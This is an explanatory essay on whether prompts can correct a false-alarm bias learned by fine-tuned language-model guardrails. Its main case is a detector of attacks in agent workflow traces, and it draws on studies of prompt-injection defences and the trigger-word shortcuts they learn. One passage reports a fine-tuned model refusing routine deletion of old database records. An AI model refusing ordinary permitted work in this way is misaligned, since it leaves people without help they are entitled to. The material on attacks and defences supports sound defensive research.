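# Whether Prompting Can Correct a Bias That a Classifier Learned in Training

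## How language models are used as classifiers and how their errors are counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Many companies now use language models as classifiers because the categories they care about (an attack on a computer system, a request for help with a crime, an attempt to trick a chatbot) depend on what a text means and not only on which words it contains. Such a classifier often serves as a guardrail, a filter that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks any it flags as harmful.

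Guardrails miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. If a detector flags harmless cases too often, people stop reading its alerts and it becomes useless. When the model's training causes the excess false alarms, the easiest remedy to try is better instructions. Whether instructions can work in that situation is disputed, and the answer depends on how a language model reaches a verdict.

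### From predicting text to giving a verdict

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. To get a verdict, a developer writes a prompt that describes the task, presents the case and asks for one of two words, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The more probable word is the verdict. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used this method for yes-or-no tasks, with meaningful option names such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1.

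In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) write *f*(*p*, *x*) for the output of a model *f* given a prompt *p* and an input *x*. The output is 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass". Changing *p* produces a different classifier without changing the model's weights.

A prompt can contain instructions, an indicator list and few-shot examples. Instructions state the task or the policy. An indicator list names signs that a case is harmful, such as "sends data to an unknown address", or harmless, such as "writes a routine backup". Few-shot examples are cases with their correct labels, placed before the case to judge; a prompt without any is "zero-shot". The GPT-3 experiments typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as the model's input could hold. Learning from examples in this way is called in-context learning, although the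 model's weights do not change. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes it as a way to activate knowledge that the model already has from its original training.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The developer takes a model already trained on a huge body of general text and trains it further on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more probable. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a fine-tuned judge (a model that grades the output of other models) into collecting the data, designing a prompt template and training the model. The template matters because a fine-tuned classifier still takes a prompt, and its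 training paired that prompt, or one much like it, with the correct answer thousands of times.

Llama Guard, a content-safety classifier from Meta, is a modest-scale example of the whole process. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. In-house experts labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses by category of harm. The team trained the model on three quarters of these pairs for 500 steps, or about one pass through the data. The trained model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, then lists any categories that the text violates. Its input still contains written guidelines for each category. Users can replace these guidelines, or add two to four examples per category, without further training.

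Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adapters. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this reduces the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The model uses the added matrices in every computation, so a model with adapters counts as a fine-tuned classifier, like Llama Guard.

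Neither fine-tuning nor prompting is plainly better for building a classifier. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) compared the two on ten datasets in five languages and found that fine-tuning often beat prompting, even when the fine-tuned model was smaller. The most effective kind of prompt was generally a codebook, a set of definitions, rules and borderline examples that works much like a detailed indicator list. Jawad and colleagues found that prompted general-purpose models could match the strongest dedicated detector in their comparison at spotting prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system). These results needn't conflict, because the tasks differ and Maggini's team prompted small open models while Jawad's used commercial ones. A fine-tuned classifier is usually faster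 and cheaper to run, but it depends on its training data, so a new policy or a new family of attacks may call for new labels and another round of training.

### Four ways to change what a classifier flags

A developer whose classifier raises too many false alarms has four levers.

| Lever | What the developer changes | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions, indicator lists, few-shot examples | Unchanged |
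| Threshold | The score above which a case counts as flagged | Unchanged |
| Retraining | The labelled examples, followed by more training | Changed |
| Retrieval augmentation | The texts or past cases that accompany each input | Unchanged |

Changes to the prompt, the threshold or the retrieved material are inference-time changes, which means the developer makes them when the model is in use rather than during training.

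In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks up texts relevant to each input in a store, and the model receives them together with the input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using 21 million passages from Wikipedia as the store. One of their tests was a classification task, deciding whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They also showed that replacing the store updates the information the system can use. They fine-tuned the model and part of the search component, but a developer can also attach a store to a finished model without changing its weights, as in the table. For an attack detector, the store might hold records of ordinary business processes. The model receives retrieved records as text in its input, just as it receives few-shot examples, but a search selects new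 records for each case.

### Counting the errors

The standard measures are all calculated from one table of counts. The table below is from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026), which tested a fine-tuned security model on 30 traces (logs of the steps that software agents took in a workflow), half of them malicious. The model could answer "malicious", "suspicious" or "benign".

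| | Model's label: malicious | Model's label: suspicious | Model's label: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmless traces | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

With "malicious" as the only label that counts as a flag, the measures are:

- True positive rate (TPR): the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Here 9 of 15, or 60%. Other names for it are recall and detection rate.
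- False positive rate (FPR): the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. Here 10 of 15, or 66.7%.
- True negative rate (TNR): the share of harmless cases that the classifier passes as harmless. Here 0 of 15.
- Precision: the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. Here 9 of 19, or 47.4%.

With two labels, the FPR and the TNR always add up to 100%. They don't here because five harmless traces were labeled suspicious, the middle category, and Del Rosario counted those as wrong answers but not as false positives. If an analyst has to review suspicious traces too, then every harmless trace in the test would need review.

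The TPR and FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, so they stay the same if the mix of harmful and harmless cases changes. Precision is calculated from a column, which includes cases from both rows, so it can change a lot when the classifier is deployed on a different mix.

### Scores, log-odds and the threshold

Each label is usually based on a numerical score. Llama Guard's score, for example, is the probability of its first token. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an introductory course, describes a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. Both emails go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if the threshold is 0.95.

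Probabilities are awkward for comparing how firmly a classifier holds to a label, because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Log-odds spread them out:

log-odds = ln( probability of "harmful" / probability of "harmless" )

The email at 0.51 has log-odds of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, and the email at 0.99 has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so these figures are also the emails' margins, the amounts by which their log-odds would have to fall before the label changed. Suppose a new sentence in the prompt lowers the log-odds of both emails by 1. The first email's probability falls to about 0.28, and it leaves the spam folder. The second email's probability falls to about 0.97, and it stays there. Anyone who saw only the labels would conclude that the sentence had affected only the first email, although it changed the log-odds of both by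 the same amount.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers the true positive rate or, at best, leaves it unchanged. The size of this tradeoff depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate harmful from harmless cases regardless of the threshold. If nearly all harmful cases score higher than nearly all harmless ones, some threshold will give few errors of either kind, but if the scores overlap heavily, none will. This is usually shown with an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the curve, while improving discrimination raises the curve itself.

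At least in a general-purpose model, changing the prompt can trade one kind of error for the other, as moving a threshold does, and it can also reduce one kind without increasing the other. Jawad and colleagues tried several prompts on gpt-4o-mini with a test set of prompt injections. Their method searches for a prompt that keeps missed attacks under a chosen limit. When they relaxed the limit from 10% to 30%, the selected prompts' false positive rate fell from 42% to 14%, while missed attacks rose from 2% to 20%. They also compared a plain prompt with one from an automatic prompt optimiser. The model flagged 10% of the harmless cases with either prompt, but it missed 60% of the attacks with the plain prompt and 33% with the optimised one. Moving a threshold can't produce that improvement because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

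Developers often have no threshold to adjust because, as the same paper points out, many hosted models don't return token probabilities. The interface to Anthropic's Claude models has no setting for them, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. A developer who can't retrain the model then has the prompt as the main control.

### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Half of the 30 test traces were malicious, but the share would be far smaller in a working company. For example, a company might run 10,000 workflows a day, 1% of them malicious, and check them with a classifier that has the rates in the table.

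| | Workflows | Rate of flagging | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 66.7% | about 6,600 |

Of some 6,660 alerts, 60 are real, which makes the precision about 0.9%. On the balanced test it was 47.4%, and nothing about the classifier has changed. The general formula is Bayes' theorem, with *b* for the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful:

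precision = *b* × TPR / ( *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR )

Catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 1.5% (100 of 6,700). For half of the alerts to be real at the original 60% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. The original share of 0.9% is slightly below the base rate of 1%, so an analyst who ignored the alerts and opened workflows at random would find attacks just as often. The share is below the base rate because the false positive rate is higher than the true positive rate, although with 15 traces of each kind, the difference is a single trace.

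Security researchers have known for decades that when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring about the alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put most machine-learning detectors at around one false alarm per hundred harmless events. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the base rate,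 and warns that precision is misleading when a test set contains a larger share of attacks than real traffic does.

The developer in the example needs to cut the false positive rate about a hundredfold without missing attacks that the classifier already catches. Retraining requires labelled data and computing time, and retrieval requires a store of relevant cases. Rewriting the prompt takes an afternoon and has been shown to change the verdicts of general-purpose models. A fine-tuned classifier, however, may have a learned bias, a systematic lean towards one label, such as "harmful", that comes from its training. The question is whether a prompt can correct that bias.

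## An experiment in which a better prompt changed nothing

Ron Del Rosario, who works at the software company SAP, fine-tuned a model to spot attacks in logs of AI agents at work, and found in December 2025 that it also flagged most of the harmless logs. A much more detailed prompt changed none of the reported figures. Del Rosario concluded that no prompt could fix the problem and that fixing it would require retraining or retrieval.

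### The model and its training

The model was meant to catch attacks that unfold over several steps, each of which may look ordinary by itself. For example, an agent might open a folder, read 2.3 MB of documents, and five seconds later upload 2.3 MB to an outside website. To catch this, a classifier has to look at the whole sequence. Software teams record such sequences as traces. The traces in Del Rosario's prompt have one line per step, giving the time, the agent, the action and whether it succeeded.

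Del Rosario started from Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights from Cisco's Foundation AI team. The team had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on a large body of cybersecurity text, and then trained it to hold conversations and follow instructions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting model scored 2 points higher than Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. So before Del Rosario fine-tuned it, the model could follow written instructions about as well as others of its size.

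The fine-tuning corpus had 80,851 examples: 45,825 from 18 existing datasets and 35,026 synthetic workflow traces generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Del Rosario trained low-rank adapters on a compressed copy of the model for 1,500 steps of 8 examples each. This came to 12,000 examples, or 0.148 epochs (full passes through the data), so the model never saw about 85% of the corpus in this round. Del Rosario kept the run short to avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task.

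Two smaller rounds of 500 steps each followed. The first added 111 examples based on published lists of ways AI agents fail or are attacked. The second added 30 examples to cover remaining gaps, including analysis of multi-step attack chains. If these rounds used only the new examples, still at 8 per step, the model went through the set of 111 about 36 times and the set of 30 about 133 times. The last 30 examples could then have shaped the model far more than one would expect from so few.

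The training worked well by one measure. On 70 multiple-choice security questions that Del Rosario wrote, the original model answered 30 correctly and the final version answered 52. Some questions described a short trace and asked what was wrong with it. Problems appeared when the model had to judge traces without a list of possible attacks to choose from.

### The test on 30 traces

The final model had to label each of the 30 traces BENIGN, SUSPICIOUS or MALICIOUS. It labeled 9 of the 15 malicious traces and 10 of the 15 harmless ones MALICIOUS. It labeled the other 11 SUSPICIOUS and none BENIGN.

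The middle label is why a false positive rate of 66.7% can stand beside a true negative rate of 0%. It also affects Del Rosario's accuracy figure of 30%, which treats every SUSPICIOUS answer as a mistake, whichever kind of trace it was about. Other ways of counting give quite different figures for the same answers:

| How SUSPICIOUS counts | TPR | FPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong (Del Rosario's method) | 60% | 66.7% | 0% | 30% |
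| As a flag | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| As a pass | 60% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

In every row, the model flagged harmless traces at least as often as malicious ones, so it is unclear whether it could tell them apart at all.

Del Rosario describes some of the false alarms. The model flagged one workflow, which ended by producing a chart, as "tool chaining with harmful intent". Another false alarm was a CI/CD pipeline, which automatically tests and releases code. The pipeline copied the code, ran the tests, built the program, and deployed it to a staging server, where teams try out software before releasing it. The model labeled this "privilege escalation", which means gaining access rights one should not have, although none of these steps grants anyone new rights.

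Del Rosario concluded that the training data contained too few harmless workflows, so the model had learned to treat any sequence of several actions as a potential threat.

### What the enhanced prompt contained

To test whether better instructions could offset this, Del Rosario wrote an enhanced prompt and reran the same 30 traces. The plain prompt suggested on the model's public page (*agentic-safety-gguf*, under Del Rosario's account name, guerilla7) only asks the model to analyse a trace for security threats and pick one of the three labels. The enhanced prompt adds three kinds of material.

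The prompt first tells the model that it is a cybersecurity expert. It then says that most enterprise workflows are benign and gives data processing, reporting, monitoring, backups and CI/CD as typical examples. It tells the model to answer MALICIOUS only when there are clear signs of an attack, such as credential theft or unauthorised data transfers. It also describes common harmless sequences, such as reading data, processing it, and then saving or emailing the result.

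The first of two indicator lists gives four signs of a harmless trace: standard business workflows, normal use of software interfaces, data going to authorised destinations, and system maintenance. The second gives five signs of a malicious trace: data sent to unauthorised domains, harvested credentials, privileges beyond the authorised scope, agents coordinating an attack, and breaches of privacy or compliance rules.

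In the main text, Del Rosario describes the prompt's two few-shot examples as demonstrations of how to classify benign workflows correctly, but the full prompt in the appendix has one benign and one malicious example. In the benign one, an agent queries a database, generates a PDF and emails it to a manager. In the malicious one, an agent reads a system's password file and sends credentials to a site called attacker-server.com.

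The prompt then presents the trace to be judged and instructs the model to choose one of the three labels, explain its reasoning, and "identify any attack patterns".

Parts of the prompt directly address the known false alarms. For example, it lists CI/CD as an ordinary business activity, and the model had wrongly flagged a CI/CD pipeline. The model still didn't label that pipeline, or any other harmless trace, BENIGN.

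Other features of the prompt may have weakened it. Both lists describe the two extremes, and neither the instructions nor the examples explain when to use the middle category, SUSPICIOUS. A cautious model could therefore follow the whole prompt and still label a harmless trace SUSPICIOUS. Each worked example also states the verdict alongside the trace, and the sample reply then repeats it, so the examples show how to copy a verdict more than how to reach one. The sample replies also put the label before the reasoning, so a model that follows this format writes the label before any analysis that might change it.

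The malicious example is also easy to recognize, because few real attackers would name their server "attacker-server". It offers little help with a trace that shares features with both lists, such as a legitimate backup to an outside storage provider.

### The result

| | Original prompt | Enhanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious traces labelled MALICIOUS | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Harmless traces labelled MALICIOUS | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
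| Harmless traces labelled BENIGN | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Correct answers | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Del Rosario reports the results as totals, which would match even if some traces had swapped labels. Still, the prompt did not correct the bias. Although it included the information that most workflows are harmless, the model still labeled two thirds of the harmless ones malicious.

Del Rosario concluded from this that "inference-time modifications cannot overcome training-level bias", and considered the null result more significant than a partial improvement would have been because it "definitively rules out prompt-based solutions". Elsewhere in the paper, Del Rosario is more cautious, listing the small test sets and single runs among the limitations and calling for a larger evaluation of at least 500 traces.

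### Was the training data 90% attacks?

Del Rosario traces the false alarms to a corpus that was an "estimated 90% attack-focused". The model's public page puts it more strongly, as "90% malicious". Neither description fits the paper's own list of datasets, which breaks down as follows:

| Part of the corpus | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic workflow traces | 35,026 | 43% |
| Ratings of how helpful answers are (HelpSteer, UltraFeedback) | 14,928 | 18% |
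| General security knowledge (Foundation-Sec Base) | 10,796 | 13% |
| Factual accuracy (HaluEval, TruthfulQA) | 4,131 | 5% |
| Thirteen smaller sets on harmful requests, attacks, unsafe code and AI safety | 15,970 | 20% |

Data on helpfulness, general security and factual accuracy make up 37% of the corpus, so at most 63% of it can be attack-focused. Counting general security knowledge as attack-focused would raise that limit to 76%, still well short of 90%.

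The estimate may be closer to the truth for the workflow traces alone, which probably matter most because they look like the test. Del Rosario describes the synthetic traces as covering attacks that develop over time, attacks coordinated between agents, stealthy privilege escalation and regulatory violations, all of which are harmful. The paper gives no count of benign traces, though Del Rosario calls them "underrepresented", which suggests there were at least some. The share of attacks among the traces could be 90%, higher or lower.

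So it's plausible that the model saw many harmful workflows and few harmless ones, but the 90% figure doesn't establish it. Del Rosario also writes that the prompt experiment proves that the false alarms come from the composition of the data and not from the model's architecture. But the experiment changed only the prompt and used the same data and architecture in both runs, so it can't show which of the two is responsible.

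The paper contains a hint that the lean towards MALICIOUS may also come partly from what the training rewarded as a good answer. Del Rosario compares how the first and final versions of the fine-tuned model responded to some everyday requests. The first version wrote code to delete database records more than 30 days old, but the final version refused, on the grounds that such a deletion needs human approval, a verified backup and an audit log. Del Rosario marks this refusal as correct, along with a refusal to write code for automated network scanning. Deleting old records is routine in many companies, and a model that has learned to treat it as dangerous may well treat routine traces as dangerous too. If so, adding harmless traces to the training data might not remove all of the bias.

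### The proposed remedies

Del Rosario proposes two ways forward. The first is a new version of the model, V5, trained on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious traces. The second keeps the current model and adds retrieval augmentation, with a store of at least 10,000 benign workflows. Del Rosario suggests that retrieval could "potentially" perform about as well as V5 without full retraining.

The paper gives two sets of targets for V5, one with the results of the trace test and a stricter one in the discussion of limitations:

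| | Measured | Target with the test results | Target under limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 66.7% | 30–50% | below 35% |
| TPR | 60% | 75–85% | at least 95% |
| TNR | 0% | not given | at least 65% |
| Accuracy | 30% | not given | at least 75% |

Del Rosario expects the first set to make the model fit for production use, which looks optimistic when attacks are rare. At the best end of the first range, with an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 85%, the company with 10,000 workflows a day, 1% of them malicious, would get 85 real alerts and 2,970 false ones daily. Under 3% of its alerts would be real. The stricter targets give about the same precision because they allow an FPR of up to 35%.

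The training plan would also use only a small part of the new dataset. Del Rosario proposes 500 to 1,000 further steps. At 8 examples per step, the model would train on 4,000 to 8,000 of the 160,000 traces, or at most 5%. If the plan is sound, a far smaller balanced dataset would be enough for a first attempt and much cheaper to build.

Del Rosario does not appear to have published results for either remedy. In June 2026, the update log on the model's public page still listed only the original release of 29 December 2025, and the page still described V5 as a proposal. Del Rosario also co-wrote *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), but that paper is about attackers who corrupt the databases that AI agents consult. The claim that retraining or retrieval would succeed where the prompt failed is therefore still a prediction.

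### The argument in four premises

Del Rosario's case against prompting rests on four premises:

1. The false alarms come from the training mix. The model saw many attacks and few harmless workflows, so it learned to treat any multi-step sequence as a threat.
2. The enhanced prompt was a fair test. It contained the kinds of guidance that ought to help if guidance can help at all.
3. If a fair test of prompting produces no change, then no prompt could work.
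4. If no prompt can work, the developer needs retraining on balanced data or retrieval augmentation.

Del Rosario states the first, third and fourth more or less outright. The second is implicit, but the argument depends on it, because the failure of a badly designed prompt would be little evidence that a good one would fail too.

The first premise matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A prompt might fail whatever causes the false alarms, but balancing the training data is the natural remedy only if the imbalance causes them. If the model cannot tell harmless traces from malicious ones, balanced data might make it label more traces BENIGN and miss more attacks.

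The argument depends most on the third premise, because that premise generalizes from one prompt, one model and 30 traces to every possible prompt. It also assumes that a prompt has no effect if it changes no labels, which we can't tell from the labels alone.

The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with Del Rosario's own conclusion. Retrieval also happens at inference time, and it adds text to the model's input just as the enhanced prompt did. If nothing done at inference time can overcome a bias from training, retrieval can't either. But if retrieval can, then some text in the input can correct the model, and we need to know what that text has that Del Rosario's prompt lacked. The premise also omits the threshold, which a developer with access to the model's weights, as Del Rosario had, can adjust without retraining.

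## Three different causes of false alarms

Del Rosario's first premise is that the attack-heavy training mix caused the false alarms. Del Rosario calls the fault "training-level bias", which could mean three things. The model may flag traces as if attacks were as common in use as they were in training (a shifted prior). It may react to a surface feature that harmless traces share with attacks (a shortcut). Or its scores may fail to separate harmful from harmless traces (a lack of discrimination). Users would notice too many false alarms in each case, but the remedies and the chances that a prompt will help differ.

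### A shifted prior

A prior is the probability that a case is harmful before anyone has looked at it. Classifiers learn one from their training data. If 90% of the training examples are attacks, a model that answers "attack" whenever the evidence is unclear will usually be right, and training reinforces the habit. This habit causes false alarms when the model is used where attacks are less common. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a medical example. Researchers often study a disease by recruiting equal numbers of people with and without it. A model trained on that sample will overestimate the risk in a population where the disease is rarer.

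The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of "harmful" divided by the probability of "harmless"). Let *R*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio of a case *x*, meaning how many times more common such a case is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Then:

odds in training = *R*(*x*) × training prior odds

odds in use = *R*(*x*) × deployment prior odds

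Dividing the second line by the first removes *R*(*x*):

new odds = old odds × (deployment prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

Saerens and colleagues derive this rule in terms of probabilities, as does Elkan in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Suppose that 90% of the training cases were attacks but only half of the cases in deployment are. The prior odds of an attack are then 9 in training and 1 in deployment, so the rule divides every case's odds by 9. A score of 0.85 has odds of 5.67, which become 0.63, or a probability of 0.39. The table shows this correction for several scores, along with the much larger correction for a company where 1% of workflows are malicious.

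| Original score | Corrected for 50% attacks | Corrected for 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

On the log-odds scale, the first correction subtracts 2.2 from every case's score and the second subtracts 6.8. Neither changes the order of the cases, so a developer can get the same labels by raising the threshold instead. For the 50% setting, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.9.

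If a shifted prior is the only fault, retraining is unnecessary. Elkan proves that moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 is equivalent to training on nine times as many harmless examples, provided the extra examples are of the same kind as the old ones. Elkan advises training on the data as they are and adjusting the decisions afterwards. The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and correct answers do no harm, the best threshold for an accurate probability is 0.1, so some lean towards flagging can be deliberate.

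The derivation assumes that *R*(*x*) stays the same, so harmful cases in use must resemble those in training, and so must harmless cases. That's doubtful for Del Rosario's model, because much of its harmless training data was material like ratings of helpful answers, which look nothing like a backup log. The size of the correction is also uncertain. If attacks made up 63% of the corpus instead of 90%, the odds would fall by a factor of 1.7 instead of 9.

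Saerens and colleagues offer a way to check for a shifted prior using scores but no correct labels. The procedure starts from the share of harmful cases in training, corrects the scores of a batch of new cases with the rule above, and takes the average corrected score as a new estimate of the harmful share. It then repeats the correction with the new estimate until the estimate settles. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of the cases. When the true share was 10%, the procedure estimated it at 14.7%, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. A statistical test based on the same estimates detected a shift in all ten runs at every shifted share and found none in the ten runs without a shift.

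### Why the correction is harder with a language model

The rule treats the scores as probabilities of harm, so it works best if they are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 should be harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several safety classifiers and found that Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe cases well but gave unreliable probabilities. The paper also counts errors that a classifier makes with more than 90% confidence. A ninefold correction can't reverse the false alarms among these errors, because it only reverses verdicts with scores up to 0.9.

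A threshold can still work when a classifier's scores are badly calibrated. Elkan discusses naive Bayes, an older type of classifier whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 but usually rank cases correctly. The solution there is to choose the threshold by testing on cases with known labels instead of calculating it. This would also work for a language model, so long as harmful cases score higher than harmless ones.

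Another approach is to measure the model's bias directly. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 an input with no content, such as "N/A", and measured the probability it gave each label. Any preference for one label couldn't come from the input, so they rescaled the model's outputs to remove it. For example, if a model gives "N/A" a 0.8 probability of being "harmful", the odds are 4 to 1, and the method divides the odds of "harmful" for every real case by 4. Contextual calibration, as the method is called, was designed for general-purpose models that learn a task from a prompt. In a model fine-tuned on workflow logs, an empty log may be so unlike the training data that the model's response to it reveals little about its bias on real logs.

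Part of the lean may also be a preference for a word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, separates this preference from a model's threshold for acting by swapping the meanings of "Yes" and "No". If a model needs 3 units of evidence to act under the usual coding and 1 unit under the reversed coding, its real threshold is 2, and its preference for one word shifts that by 1 in either direction. Del Rosario's model could similarly prefer the word MALICIOUS, which had appeared in its security training. Renaming the labels would show whether it does.

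All of these methods need scores, and Del Rosario reports only labels. Someone with the model's weights can read off the probability of each label at the point where the model writes it. This works poorly if the model writes its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then and the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. With a hosted model that returns only text, a developer could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this would have been uninformative at Del Rosario's temperature setting of 0.1. Lower temperatures make a model choose the most probable word more often. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by ten, so a label with a probability of 60% against one alternative comes out about 98% of the time.

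Changing the temperature is no substitute for adjusting a threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials of a factual task across three models and found that temperature changed both the models' bias and how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

### A shortcut

A shifted prior raises every score by the same factor, while a shortcut raises only the scores of cases with a certain feature. If the word "bypass" appears in many attacks and few harmless texts in the training data, a model can label those data correctly by looking for the word. Training only checks the model's answer against the label, so nothing pushes the model to learn the harder task of judging what the writer wants.

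Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts in two kinds of defense against prompt injection. The first kind, represented by StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tunes the assistant itself. StruQ teaches it to treat marked-off data differently from instructions, and SecAlign trains it on pairs of good and bad responses to an attack. The second kind is a separate detector that screens text before the assistant receives it. The team used all of them as classifiers and measured how often they flagged ordinary harmless prompts, and how often they flagged 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of attacks. They also retested the separate detectors on the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

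| System | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence training | 2.2% | 7.1% | not reported |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% | not reported |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% | not reported |
| Mistral, no defence training | 0.9% | 2.7% | not reported |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% | not reported |
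| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% | not reported |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues write that trigger words raise false refusals by 40 to 50 points in both kinds of system, but in their figures only ProtectAI v2 and LakeraGuard show a rise that large. Among the fine-tuned assistants, the largest rise is 16 points, and one assistant shows no rise. The last column is the best evidence of a shortcut, because it compares the same prompts with and without the trigger words. Removing the words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of PromptGuard's. It made almost no difference to Deepset, which also flagged two thirds of the ordinary harmless prompts. Most of Deepset's false alarms must therefore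 have another cause, perhaps its threshold or a poor ability to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

A model can also use a text's position as a shortcut. Li and colleagues gave models two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer the first question 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6% of the time. Without defence training, Mistral failed to answer each question between 2% and 3% of the time. Injected instructions usually come late in a prompt, so the model with SecAlign had apparently learned to treat whatever comes later as an injection.

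In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) looked more closely at what sets off a refusal. They used 61 harmless passages of technical documentation containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half were on general topics, such as ignoring whitespace when comparing two files. The rest were about security, such as bypassing certificate checks on a test machine.

| Model | General text refused | Security text refused |
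|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 22 of 31 (71.0%) |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 14 of 31 (45.2%) |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 20 of 31 (64.5%) |

StruQ's refusals hardly depended on the topic, which fits a model that reacts to trigger words alone. SecAlign's refusals mostly required both a trigger word and a security topic. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models refuse harmless text in general, because Li and Zhao picked passages that defended models had refused and undefended models had accepted. The difference between the two SecAlign columns is more informative than the percentages in either one.

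A shortcut can also cause missed attacks, whereas a prior shifted towards "harmful" would make them rarer. Li and Zhao tested attacks written in an encoding such as Base64, which hides the telltale words. Of these attacks, 86% got past Llama 3 with StruQ, compared with 14% for Llama 3 without defence training. They had selected many of the attacks because defended models missed them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary attacks. A higher threshold would not prevent these misses, and would reduce false alarms only by letting through more of the attacks that the model catches.

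A model can learn a shortcut even when its training labels are correct. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) fine-tuned a model on a set of conversations that included about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a news text was written by a person or an AI. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, however, it became more likely to call a human text AI-written than to call an AI text AI-written, because the features that indicate AI authorship in news writing indicated human authorship in the chats.

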